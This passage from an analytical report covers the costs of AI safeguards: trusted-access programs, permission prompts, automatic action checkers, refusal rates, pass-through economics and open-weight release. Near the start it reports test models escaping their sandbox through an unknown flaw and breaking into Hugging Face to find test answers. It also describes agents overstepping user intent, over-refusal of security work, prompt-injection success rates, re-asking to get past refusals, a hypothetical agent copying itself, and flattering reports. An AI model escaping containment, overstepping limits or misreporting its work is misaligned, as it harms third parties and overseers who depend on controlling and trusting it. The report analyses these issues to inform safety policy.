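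Sacks's argument looked weaker a day later, on July 21, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the break-in during an internal test of hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers it runs in its products to measure the most they could do. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

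The incident therefore supports both sides. Safeguards on hosted models hindered the victim, and the attack came from models running without the usual safeguards. No criminal was involved, so the incident is poor evidence for the common claim that criminals escape the alignment tax by using unrestricted models. It does show how much damage a frontier model can do to a third party when its developer reduces its safeguards.

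Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty* that switching models after the refusals delayed Hugging Face's response, but the company's disclosure doesn't include the length of the delay. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's Talos security research group, notes that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it had the skills to switch quickly, which most companies lack. He recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and have a fallback ready.

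### Trusted access

A provider that can't tell a defender from an attacker by reading the request can try to find out who is asking. Under trusted access, users who pass an identity or purpose check get looser safeguards or stronger models. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access program after the break-in, too late to help with the first analysis.

OpenAI calls the program Daybreak and divides it into two levels. Daybreak Blue is for work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking code for flaws. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research, including writing working attacks to prove that a flaw is real.

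OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests involving advanced techniques, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist version available through Red, completed 95.0%.

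Blue made so little difference because it removed only the filters around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had also learned in training to refuse such requests, and approval didn't undo that training. OpenAI had to train a different model to reduce refusals.

The test concentrates on techniques that are dangerous in the wrong hands. One of OpenAI's examples asks for complete code to bypass a Mac's password protection and decrypt Chrome's stored cookies. A security researcher might want that code, but so would a thief. Blue is mainly for milder work that the filters had been catching by mistake, so the 1.5% doesn't mean that 98.5% of defenders' requests are wrongly refused.

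Anthropic has three levels in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which it reorganized in October 2026.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks and the tools for them | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
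| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Everyday security work isn't supposed to require special access. Anthropic lets all users review code for security, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, fix known problems and sort through security alerts. But its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and attempts to confirm that an attack works.

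Approval comes with its own requirements. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply their business registration details and confirm that they meet certain security standards, which get stricter at each level. Anthropic also retains data from people in the program to monitor for misuse. Organizations already exempt from data retention for certain models can keep that exemption for internal work.

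OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity company Persona checks applicants' government IDs, and that OpenAI considers signals such as the condition of their devices. The key protects the public as well as the user, since a stolen account with looser safeguards would be valuable to a criminal.

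These checks also produce errors. OpenAI admits that it removed some individual users' access because of a technical error in its verification process, and that they had to apply again with no guarantee of success. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes losing access a day after receiving it. Another user writes in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* that he had been in the program since April but couldn't use the new security settings with his work address. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, so he opened one and failed the identity check there. Support staff can't overturn or explain a failed check. A few forum posts can't show how common such failures are, but these users were wrongly refused when they sought access to the program, instead of when they sent a request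 to the model.

Even approved applicants may not get reduced refusals on the newest models. At the end of November, OpenAI offered Blue users reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but kept the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol unless the user had Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher has to use an older model to get fewer refusals. Both companies also warn that approved users will still get some refusals.

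In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer complains angrily about safeguards and access checks. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for easy security improvements in a product he works on. It found a problem that could be fixed in one line, but then a safeguard stopped the work. He objected to waiting several days for approval, handing over an identity document and giving up control of his data when he might still be rejected. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in Europe, which confirmed the problem and helped him fix it.

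Some of his complaints go too far. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest level within two days, and approved users can keep exemptions from data retention. But he was checking and repairing his own product, which is close to the everyday work that Anthropic says needs no approval. If its classifiers had matched its written policy, he probably wouldn't have needed to consider applying.

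Applying for trusted access takes time at the start but can save users the time they would lose to later refusals. Suppose that applying takes three hours and that each refusal wastes 15 minutes. If approval ended the refusals, a user would recover the three hours after avoiding 12 of them. An analyst who runs into four refusals a day would get there in three days, but an engineer who runs into one a month would need a year and might reasonably not bother applying. Trusted access works best for people whose main job is security and much less well for the far larger number who deal with it occasionally.

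It also has to be in place before an emergency. Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, helped write a post-mortem of the Hugging Face break-in. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," he wrote. Even a two-day decision, which is quick for a company planning ahead, is very slow when an intruder is already in its systems.

A company's approval doesn't automatically extend to its customers either. OpenAI doesn't let approved companies extend Daybreak to their own customers, and directs those companies to a separate partner program. Anthropic accepts applications from security firms whose staff use the model on a client's behalf and hand over the finished work, but not yet for products that let the client instruct the model directly. A small business that buys security software may therefore get an assistant with all the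 ordinary safeguards, even if the vendor has approval for its own staff.

### Permission prompts

A coding agent can run commands, delete files and send data over the internet, so providers usually make it ask the user before doing anything that could cause harm. These requests interrupt the user, and the agent does nothing while it waits for an answer.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid these prompts. One is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it from damaging anything outside. This is safe but takes work to maintain, because the user has to configure each new ability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. The other is a setting that skips all permission checks, which takes no work to maintain but offers no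 protection.

Many Claude Code users turn off some or all permission checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. About 62% of users have either used the bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any code.

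Users can avoid the alignment tax most easily by turning off the check on the model's actions. They don't have to download a model, retrain it or change provider. The model itself doesn't change, so it keeps all the refusals its developer trained into it.

Users who keep approval prompts on may not get much protection from them. They approve 97% of commands. A careful reviewer would also approve most of them, since most are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they seem to read plans more closely than individual commands.

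Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Every extra prompt takes up the user's time and seems to make the next one less useful.

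The testers were not risking their own code, so people working on real projects may well be more careful. But even if real users caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. Users who click "approve" on everything bear the full alignment tax and get almost none of the safety it was meant to provide.

### What an automatic checker changes

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most of the prompts with a classifier that decides whether each action can go ahead. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the classifier, as do edits inside the user's project, which are easy to undo. Everything else goes through a fast first check that is biased towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the classifier reasons through it more carefully before deciding.

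The classifier receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The two-step design wrongly blocks fewer actions than the first check alone, but it also misses more that should be blocked. Of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first check alone. In most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who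 asks the agent to "clean up" some work, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and would have allowed 6 that they stopped. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

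OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar checker called auto-review. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to compare the products, and it tested them with instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. These attacks succeeded 19% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and just under 6% of the time with auto-review. Against Claude's latest models, no attacks succeeded in auto mode, and 0.09% succeeded even with permission checks bypassed. These results need some caution, because Anthropic commissioned the comparison with its main rival and the attacks had been developed against an earlier Claude model. The gap between OpenAI's two modes is probably more informative than the gap between the companies, because it compares the same model with and without a checker.

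Auto mode may also increase output. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). If the checker caused all of that increase, permission prompts had been reducing these users' output by a fifth. Some of the difference is probably due to which users chose to adopt auto mode.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers and took over the cost of the computing it uses. Its classifier does checking that used to take users' attention. This lowered that part of the alignment tax for users without removing the safeguard, and those who had been bypassing all checks could gain a good deal of protection with very little inconvenience.

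Auto mode still causes some interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the payroll company Gusto found a blocked action in about 10% of its sessions, though some of those blocks will have been correct. Auto mode is also less safe than actually reading every command, so Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important systems themselves.

Users who turn the checks off usually put their own work at risk, unlike someone who gets around a safeguard against weapons or fraud. But an agent with access to a company's systems can also harm colleagues and customers. At Anthropic, auto mode once stopped an agent that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed other people's training jobs. Employers therefore have a reason to want checks even if a programmer would rather have none, and administrators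 can set the default for their whole organization.

### Who runs into these costs

Most people rarely encounter a refusal. Anthropic's newer classifier for weapons-related requests, for example, refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so someone who makes 20 requests a day would be refused about once every 100 days. A malware analyst making the same number of requests would get about seven refusals a day at the rate in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. The two figures come from different models and safeguards, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger, but it would have to be far smaller for the two users to have similar experiences.

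A provider's overall refusal rate can be low even when a small group of users is refused often. If security analysts made up 0.15% of a provider's traffic, and a filter refused a third of their requests and nobody else's, the overall refusal rate would be 0.05%. The provider could truthfully publish that rate even though the filter made the product much less useful to security analysts.

Biologists are affected too. Anthropic's cyber program leaves its biology safeguards in place at every level, so a biologist who passes the checks for security work still faces the same limits on biology research.

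Within a profession, the burden is heavier for small and unusual users. To get Red Team Access from Anthropic, an established testing firm can show one recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic also considers an organization's legal environment and is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Each of these rules makes it harder for dangerous capabilities to reach the wrong people, but also excludes some people who want those capabilities for honest reasons.

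Whether users can avoid these restrictions depends on money and skill. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without a large AI server could analyze an attack the same way. Another replied that four small AI workstations would be enough to run GLM-5.2. Many companies can afford that, but someone still has to set up the machines and test the model before an attack. A programmer who is tired of permission prompts, by contrast, only has to change a setting.

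## How the cost is passed on, and which safety measures users would drop

Developers and users can each pass part of the alignment tax on to the other. Economists have a simple rule for how sellers and buyers share such a cost, but it describes markets with many of both, so it is only a starting point for AI.

### The textbook rule

The rule depends on how strongly each side responds to price. If a 1% higher price makes buyers purchase 2% less, the elasticity of demand is 2 (ignoring the minus sign). If a 1% higher price makes sellers offer 4% more, the elasticity of supply is 4. Call these Ed and Es. When a small cost falls on every unit sold, the share that buyers bear is

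buyers' share = Es / (Es + Ed)

To see why, suppose the cost is 1% of the price and buyers bear a share s of it. Buyers pay s% more, so they buy Ed × s% less. Sellers keep (1 − s)% less per unit, so they offer Es × (1 − s)% less. The amount bought must equal the amount sold, so the two reductions must be equal. Solving Ed × s = Es × (1 − s) for s gives the formula.

Suppose Es is 4 and a new classifier adds 10 cents to the cost of processing a million tokens. If Ed is 1, buyers bear 4/5 of the cost, or 80%, so the price rises by 8 cents and the provider absorbs 2. Now suppose a similar model without a classifier enters the market and raises Ed to 12. Buyers then bear 4/16, or 25%, so the price rises by only 2.5 cents and the provider absorbs 7.5. The Experimental Economics Center's *Elasticity and the Incidence of a Tax* (2006) explains that the burden tends to fall on the side with the less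 attractive alternatives. When users can easily avoid the alignment tax, more of it therefore falls on the developers who still pay it, and even users who never switch get a lower price.

How the cost is split doesn't depend on who pays the bill first. Weyl and Fabinger (2012) trace this principle to the 1870s in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*. If a law made users pay the 10 cents directly, the provider in the first example would have to cut its price by 2 cents to keep them, and both sides would end up where they were when the provider paid.

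### Few sellers, steady prices and refusals

The AI market has few sellers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. In many categories, including programming and health, usage was about as concentrated as if two or three companies of equal size shared the market.

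A monopolist shares costs with its buyers differently. Weyl and Fabinger show that it bears the whole of a small cost, and its buyers bear an extra loss. If demand follows a straight line and every unit costs the same to produce, the monopolist raises its price by half the cost. For the 10-cent classifier, the higher price recovers 5 cents per unit but loses sales worth about as much, so the monopolist is still 10 cents per unit worse off. Its buyers lose another 5 cents, which brings the combined loss to 15 cents per unit. AI companies presumably fall somewhere between monopoly and the textbook case.

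The price may not change for a while. Weighted by usage, the prices of closed models on OpenRouter changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A provider that adds a classifier could keep its price the same but tighten usage limits or delay a price cut, and users would then bear a cost that doesn't appear in any price list.

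An Ed of 12 is also far higher than anything researchers have measured in this market. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model, where switching should be easiest, and estimated an elasticity of about 1.1. With that elasticity and an Es of 4, buyers would bear 78% of the cost. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. But it compares different models, and better models tend to cost more and attract more users, so this is weak evidence of what happens when one provider raises its price.

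Other buyers may respond even less. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's customers are developers who want the option to switch, while large companies that have tested a model inside their own systems switch more slowly. But the estimate of 1.1 comes from day-to-day changes, and people respond more when they have longer to adjust.

Open models were roughly 90% cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, but in December 2025 they had only about 25% of OpenRouter's usage, down from 45% in August. Most buyers evidently didn't see open and closed models as close substitutes. If that is still true, developers of closed models can pass on much of a moderate alignment tax to their customers. But these figures are a year old, and none of the ten most popular models in December 2025 existed in February of that year.

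Even when switching is easy, the standard formula probably understates what buyers bear, so the 25% in the example is likely too low. Agrawal and Hoyt (2019) show in *Pass-Through in a Multiproduct World* that when a tax falls on only one of several related products, its buyers bear more than the formula implies. One likely reason is that people who switch push up the substitute's price, making it less attractive to everyone else.

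Refusals fit the formula least well because they reduce quality. Weyl and Fabinger treat an equal fall in every buyer's willingness to pay as equivalent to a tax. If false refusals made a service worth 10 cents less to everyone, the provider would cut its price by 2 cents when Ed is 1 and by 7.5 cents when Ed is 12. But false refusals fall mostly on a few professions. A malware analyst may lose much of the product's value while most customers lose nothing, so a provider that charges everyone the same has little reason to lower its price. The analyst bears almost the whole loss unless she can switch to another product. Economic models such as *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) let demand depend on quality as well as price, but a single measure of quality would not capture this difference between users.

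### One provider and several competing firms

Many people use AI through a company that has built its product on someone else's model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyzes this kind of supply chain mathematically. In one example, several competing travel agencies use the same provider's model to answer customers' questions. The chatbot might give bad legal advice about canceling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. The model has four steps:

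1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Everyone maximizes profit at each step, knowing what happened in the earlier ones, so Tsoy solves the steps in reverse order. The cost of serving a customer, including the cost of accidents, is

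c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of training data the provider uses, k is the amount the firm adds, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training. A larger b makes a lack of training more costly, and a larger β makes accidents fall faster as training increases. The provider's data is less relevant to any one firm's work, so ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the provider's training examples are worth only 100 of a travel agency's own, but every agency gets that benefit.

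Each firm has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider's training doesn't supply. If the target is 300 and the training supplies 100, the firm adds 200. If the training supplies 150, the firm adds 150.

Competition pushes this target above the level that would maximize the whole industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, and it has no reason to care about their losses. The benefit to a firm of lowering its own costs is larger than the benefit to the industry by a factor of

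(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With five firms and a γ of 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, each firm's target is then about 53% higher than the level that would maximize industry profit.

However, the firms in this example invest slightly less than the best level once the benefits to customers from cheaper and more plentiful products are counted. Even that comparison leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

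The provider may invest too little because it has to spend the money before it bargains, and the firms then keep part of the gain. Suppose both sides have equal bargaining power, ρ is 0.5 and the provider charges a flat subscription. As long as the firms still add training of their own, the provider uses only a quarter of the data that would maximize industry profit. The firms would gain by paying together for more data, but each negotiates alone.

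In that situation the finished products are no less safe, since the firms make up the difference, but the industry wastes money. Five agencies each pay for training the provider could have done once for all of them. A shortfall would be more serious if it involved flaws that only the provider can find or fix, but the model doesn't include such flaws.

A legal minimum for the finished product's safety has no effect if it is below the firms' own target. A higher minimum raises safety, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A moderate minimum can increase the industry's total profit by getting the provider to do more of the work, but a strict one reduces profits and could lead firms to stop using AI. A minimum that applies only to the provider first moves work from the firms to the provider, and makes the products safer only once the provider's training alone exceeds the firms'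 target.

Tsoy also finds that if a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability for accidents to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and safety investment and profits stay the same. As with the tax bill, it doesn't matter who pays first. By contrast, when an open-weight model is available, the firms have a better alternative and can negotiate lower fees, so the provider bears more of the cost. The provider still doesn't reduce its safety investment, provided the firms keep using its model.

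These results apply to everyday mistakes such as bad advice. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. Tsoy also assumes that more safety investment never makes the AI less useful, because companies in the model have already chosen the balance they want between safety and usefulness, and extra training only brings the AI closer to it. The model therefore excludes the false refusals that many users complain about. Its firms pay for safety only because accidents cost them money, so they would have no reason to prevent a harm that nobody could trace to them.

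### A weak rule that backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a simpler model in which regulation can make a product less safe. A general-purpose AI developer and a specialist company first agree how to divide their revenue. The developer then sets the AI's initial level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. In the main example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

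The table works through the example with revenue split equally.

| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The minimum of 0.49, just below the 0.50 the companies were already reaching, lets the developer stop investing because the specialist must now reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. Safety falls by only 2%, but the specialist loses almost all its profit. In effect, the regulator has helped the developer pass its share of the alignment tax to the specialist.

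When both companies face a high enough minimum, safety doubles and both earn more. They could have agreed to this without a law, but the specialist would have been tempted to cut back once the developer had invested. A legal minimum makes the agreement binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

Tsoy doesn't find this backfiring effect and attributes Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified costs and to the fact that they don't model competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain also seems important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their revenue shares before the developer invests, so the developer can cut safety and keep the same share. In Tsoy's model, they bargain afterwards, so a provider that has done less on safety gets a lower fee. A weak rule for downstream companies is therefore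 more worrying when a model's price doesn't depend much on its safety.

### Safety that users want for themselves

In both models, companies pay for safety because they get something back. Users pay for the same reason, so it helps to ask who benefits from each measure.

| Safety measure | Who mainly benefits | Can users see the benefit? | Would users drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | Users | Yes, immediately | No |
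| Training to report work honestly | Users | Often, but late | Rarely |
| Checks on an agent's actions | Users and their employers | Mostly after an accident | If the checks interrupt them |
| Refusing to help with weapons or fraud | Third parties | Hardly ever | If it blocks their own work |
| Finding rare or hidden misalignment | Mostly third parties | No | Probably, if it has a noticeable cost |

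Some alignment work makes an AI both safer and more profitable, which people in the field call an alignment windfall or a negative alignment tax. InstructGPT, whose answers people preferred to GPT-3's, was an early example. Similarly, a coding agent that reports its failed tests saves its user from finding out later.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, argues that such methods could become common. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. The post says that all the leading companies had adopted it because it made their products better, including some that seemed to care little about alignment. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that this kind of training improved large models but cost models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters some capability.

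In one of several good objections to the post, a reader argued that training on human feedback combines two goals, making answers helpful and making them harmless. If the people giving feedback rewarded only helpfulness, the resulting AI would probably be at least as capable. On this view, the training as a whole is worth its cost, but a developer could save money by leaving out the part that teaches refusal.

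Another reader compared alignment with other uses of the same money. If $1 million of alignment work makes a product 5% more useful, but the same amount of ordinary research would have made it 8% more useful, a company that chooses alignment improves its product but still falls behind a rival that chose ordinary research. The post's reply was that some alignment methods may be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities, which is possible but depends on the method.

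A third objection, which the post's writers accepted, was that alignment research could make today's products better on average while a safe version of a far more powerful AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one. A negative tax on chatbots is therefore weak evidence about the tax on the systems that worry researchers most.

### Safety that protects other people

Users have much less reason to pay for a measure that only protects third parties. Suppose a fraud filter costs each of a million users $1 a year in higher prices and false refusals, and prevents $10 million of losses to the public, ten times its total cost. An honest user who drops the filter still saves $1 without raising her own risk of being defrauded, because she was never going to defraud anyone.

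Her decision doesn't directly cause harm either. The harm comes from the few people who want to commit fraud, and they have the most to gain from dropping the filter. Honest users matter mainly because of their numbers. If enough of them want a service without filters, companies can profit by offering one, and fraudsters can use it too.

A business that could lose customers or face a lawsuit over a model's misuse has more reason to pay for safety measures. A bank, for example, might well pay extra for a chatbot that refuses to help someone write scam messages. This incentive depends on people being able to trace the harm to the business. It is much weaker for someone who runs a model privately, or for a harm such as a disease outbreak, where investigators may never find out which model was involved.

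### Misalignment that users can't see

Rare or hidden misalignment is the hardest case because users can't see the danger and most of the harm would fall on other people. An AI agent might do excellent work for years and then, in one unusual situation, disable a security system or copy itself to another company's computers.

Suppose this happens once in a million tasks and causes $10 million of damage, of which the user bears 1%. The expected damage is $10 per task, but the user's share is only 10 cents. If better monitoring would prevent the damage for $1 per task, it would be well worth the money for society as a whole, but a perfectly informed and selfish user would turn it down.

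Real users are not perfectly informed. Someone who gives the agent 2,000 tasks a year would expect to see the failure once in 500 years, so she would conclude from her own experience that the monitoring was useless. Better information would help, for example from an outside evaluator that tests the agent on millions of tasks, but she would still pay no more than 10 cents for the monitoring. The other $9.90 is a loss to people who aren't part of the sale.

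In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that competition can let a user do almost as well with several misaligned AIs as with one that is perfectly aligned with her. The main condition is that some weighted combination of the AIs' goals comes close to her own. In their example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each biased towards a different manufacturer's drugs. The biases cancel out if all the relevant manufacturers take part.

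They prove a version of this for a user who tests all the AIs and then picks one. The developers compete to be chosen, so the winner serves her nearly as well as an aligned AI would. In an experiment, they had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then created up to 100 imperfect copies by rewording its instructions. The best weighted combination of the copies matched the original judgments better than any single copy did.

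This is a good reason to expect competition to reduce biases that users can detect and that differ between companies. Competition doesn't help much with hidden misalignment. The user has to measure how well each AI serves her, which is difficult when failures appear once in a million tasks. If the developers all train on similar text and their models pick up the same flaw, no combination of the models will remove it. The theorems also concern only the user's interests, so an AI that served a fraudster perfectly would meet their standard.

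### Some complications

Whether users keep a safety measure depends on how much it inconveniences them as well as on who benefits. Some programmers bypass a coding agent's permission checks, even though the checks protect them, because the interruptions are certain and an accident is unlikely. Users are more likely to keep a check that runs automatically and rarely interrupts them.

Most people never notice a filter for weapons-related requests, so they have no reason to look for a product without one. A provider that cuts false refusals therefore pleases its customers and also shrinks the market for unfiltered alternatives. It can't do much about demand from people who want help with what the filter is meant to block.

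Honesty is less secure than it looks in the table. A user benefits from an honest report of failure, but at the time she may prefer a confident report of success. She can change provider if the agent's code breaks the next day, but she may never find out that a market analysis she can't check is wrong. A developer that trains its models on users' approval could then end up rewarding the more flattering answer. Dishonest reporting would become another hidden problem, except that most of the harm falls on the user herself.

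Some users also care about strangers and would pay a little to protect them. This may be one reason closed models command high prices, but Demirer and colleagues suggest others, including differences in ability that tests miss, privacy concerns and better customer support. Nobody has separated the value users place on other people's safety from these factors. Even if most users would pay for a safeguard against a catastrophe, it could still fail because of the few who wouldn't.

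## How open-weight release leaves safeguards behind

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them gets the refusals and gaps in knowledge that training left in the model, but not the filters, monitoring or account checks that run on the company's servers.

### What the download includes

| Safeguard | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present at first, but users can remove them |
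| Gaps left by filtering the training data | Present until somebody trains the missing skills back in |
| Classifiers | Absent unless whoever runs the model adds some |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer can't see how people use the model |
| Account bans and identity checks | No effect |
| Later fixes | Reach only the users who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | Removes the official download but no existing copies |

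According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai said it protected its GLM-5.3 model by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is part of the weights.

Trained refusals may be a weak obstacle even before anyone removes them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

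A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still did better than its predecessor.

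Filtering also spreads the alignment tax differently than a classifier does. A provider can switch off a classifier for a security analyst who has passed an identity check, but it can't give her access to a skill the model never learned. She loses the same ability as a criminal does, and downloading the weights doesn't restore it for either of them.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can add safeguards to it. For example, the French company Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small classifier that screens text and images against written rules. A business with a public chatbot has good reason to use such a classifier, but a fraudster does not.

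### Why nobody can take a release back

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can't recall weights once they are public. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users from finding it. But anyone who has already downloaded it can keep the copy, share it or upload it elsewhere.

Users of open-weight models can also avoid later fixes. The provider of a hosted model can change it for all its users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but someone who benefits from the flaw will keep the old one. A company that would want the fix may not know it is using the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, warns that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing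 where it came from.

Before release, a developer therefore has to judge what people will be able to do with the model for years afterwards. If somebody finds a new way to use a hosted model for fraud, its provider can add a filter that week. An open-weight developer can add one only on its own servers. It also pays nothing to screen or monitor the copies that other people run, so it avoids part of the alignment tax.

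### When a user gains by switching

Suppose a hosted model succeeds on 90% of the tasks it accepts but refuses a share r of what a user asks. An open-weight model succeeds on only 80% but refuses nothing. Out of 100 tasks, the hosted model completes 90 × (1 − r) and the open one completes 80. They are equal when

r = 1 − 80/90 = 1/9, or about 11%

If the hosted model refuses more than that, the user gets more done with the weaker model. Someone who is refused once in 2,000 requests has no reason to switch. In the study of student cyber defenders, models refused 12.2% of requests overall, just above the threshold, and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. At a 34.3% refusal rate, the hosted model would complete 59 tasks in 100. The users refused most often gain the most by switching, so they are likely to switch first.

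People with harmful aims can avoid a hosted model's safeguards by switching to an open-weight model. If a hosted model refuses 95% of a criminal's requests and succeeds at 90% of the rest, it completes 4.5 tasks in 100. He would do better with an open model that completes 10 in 100. He may therefore switch long before open models are as good as hosted ones, though how much harm he can do still depends on how capable the open model is.

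Costs move the threshold. Let v be the value of a completed task and d the extra cost per task of using the open model. With success rates q_h for the hosted model and q_o for the open one, and assuming the hosted provider charges for refused requests too, the threshold is

r* = 1 − q_o/q_h + d/(q_h × v)

The table applies this to tasks worth $10 each, with the hosted model still succeeding on 90% of those it accepts.

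| Open model's success rate | Same cost | Open model costs 90 cents more | Open model costs 90 cents less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22.2% | 32.2% | 12.2% |
| 80% | 11.1% | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| 85% | 5.6% | 15.6% | Better without any refusals |
| 88% | 2.2% | 12.2% | Better without any refusals |

As the open model catches up with the hosted one, it takes fewer refusals to make customers leave the hosted model. A provider that wanted to keep the same customers would have to refuse them less often.

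Running a model privately costs more per task for small users. If machines and an engineer's time cost $9,000 a year more than using the hosted model, that is 90 cents a task for someone with 10,000 tasks a year but $9 for someone with 1,000. At $9 a task, the threshold is above 100%, so even a hosted model that refused every task would not justify the expense. A small user can instead pay a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and charges by use.

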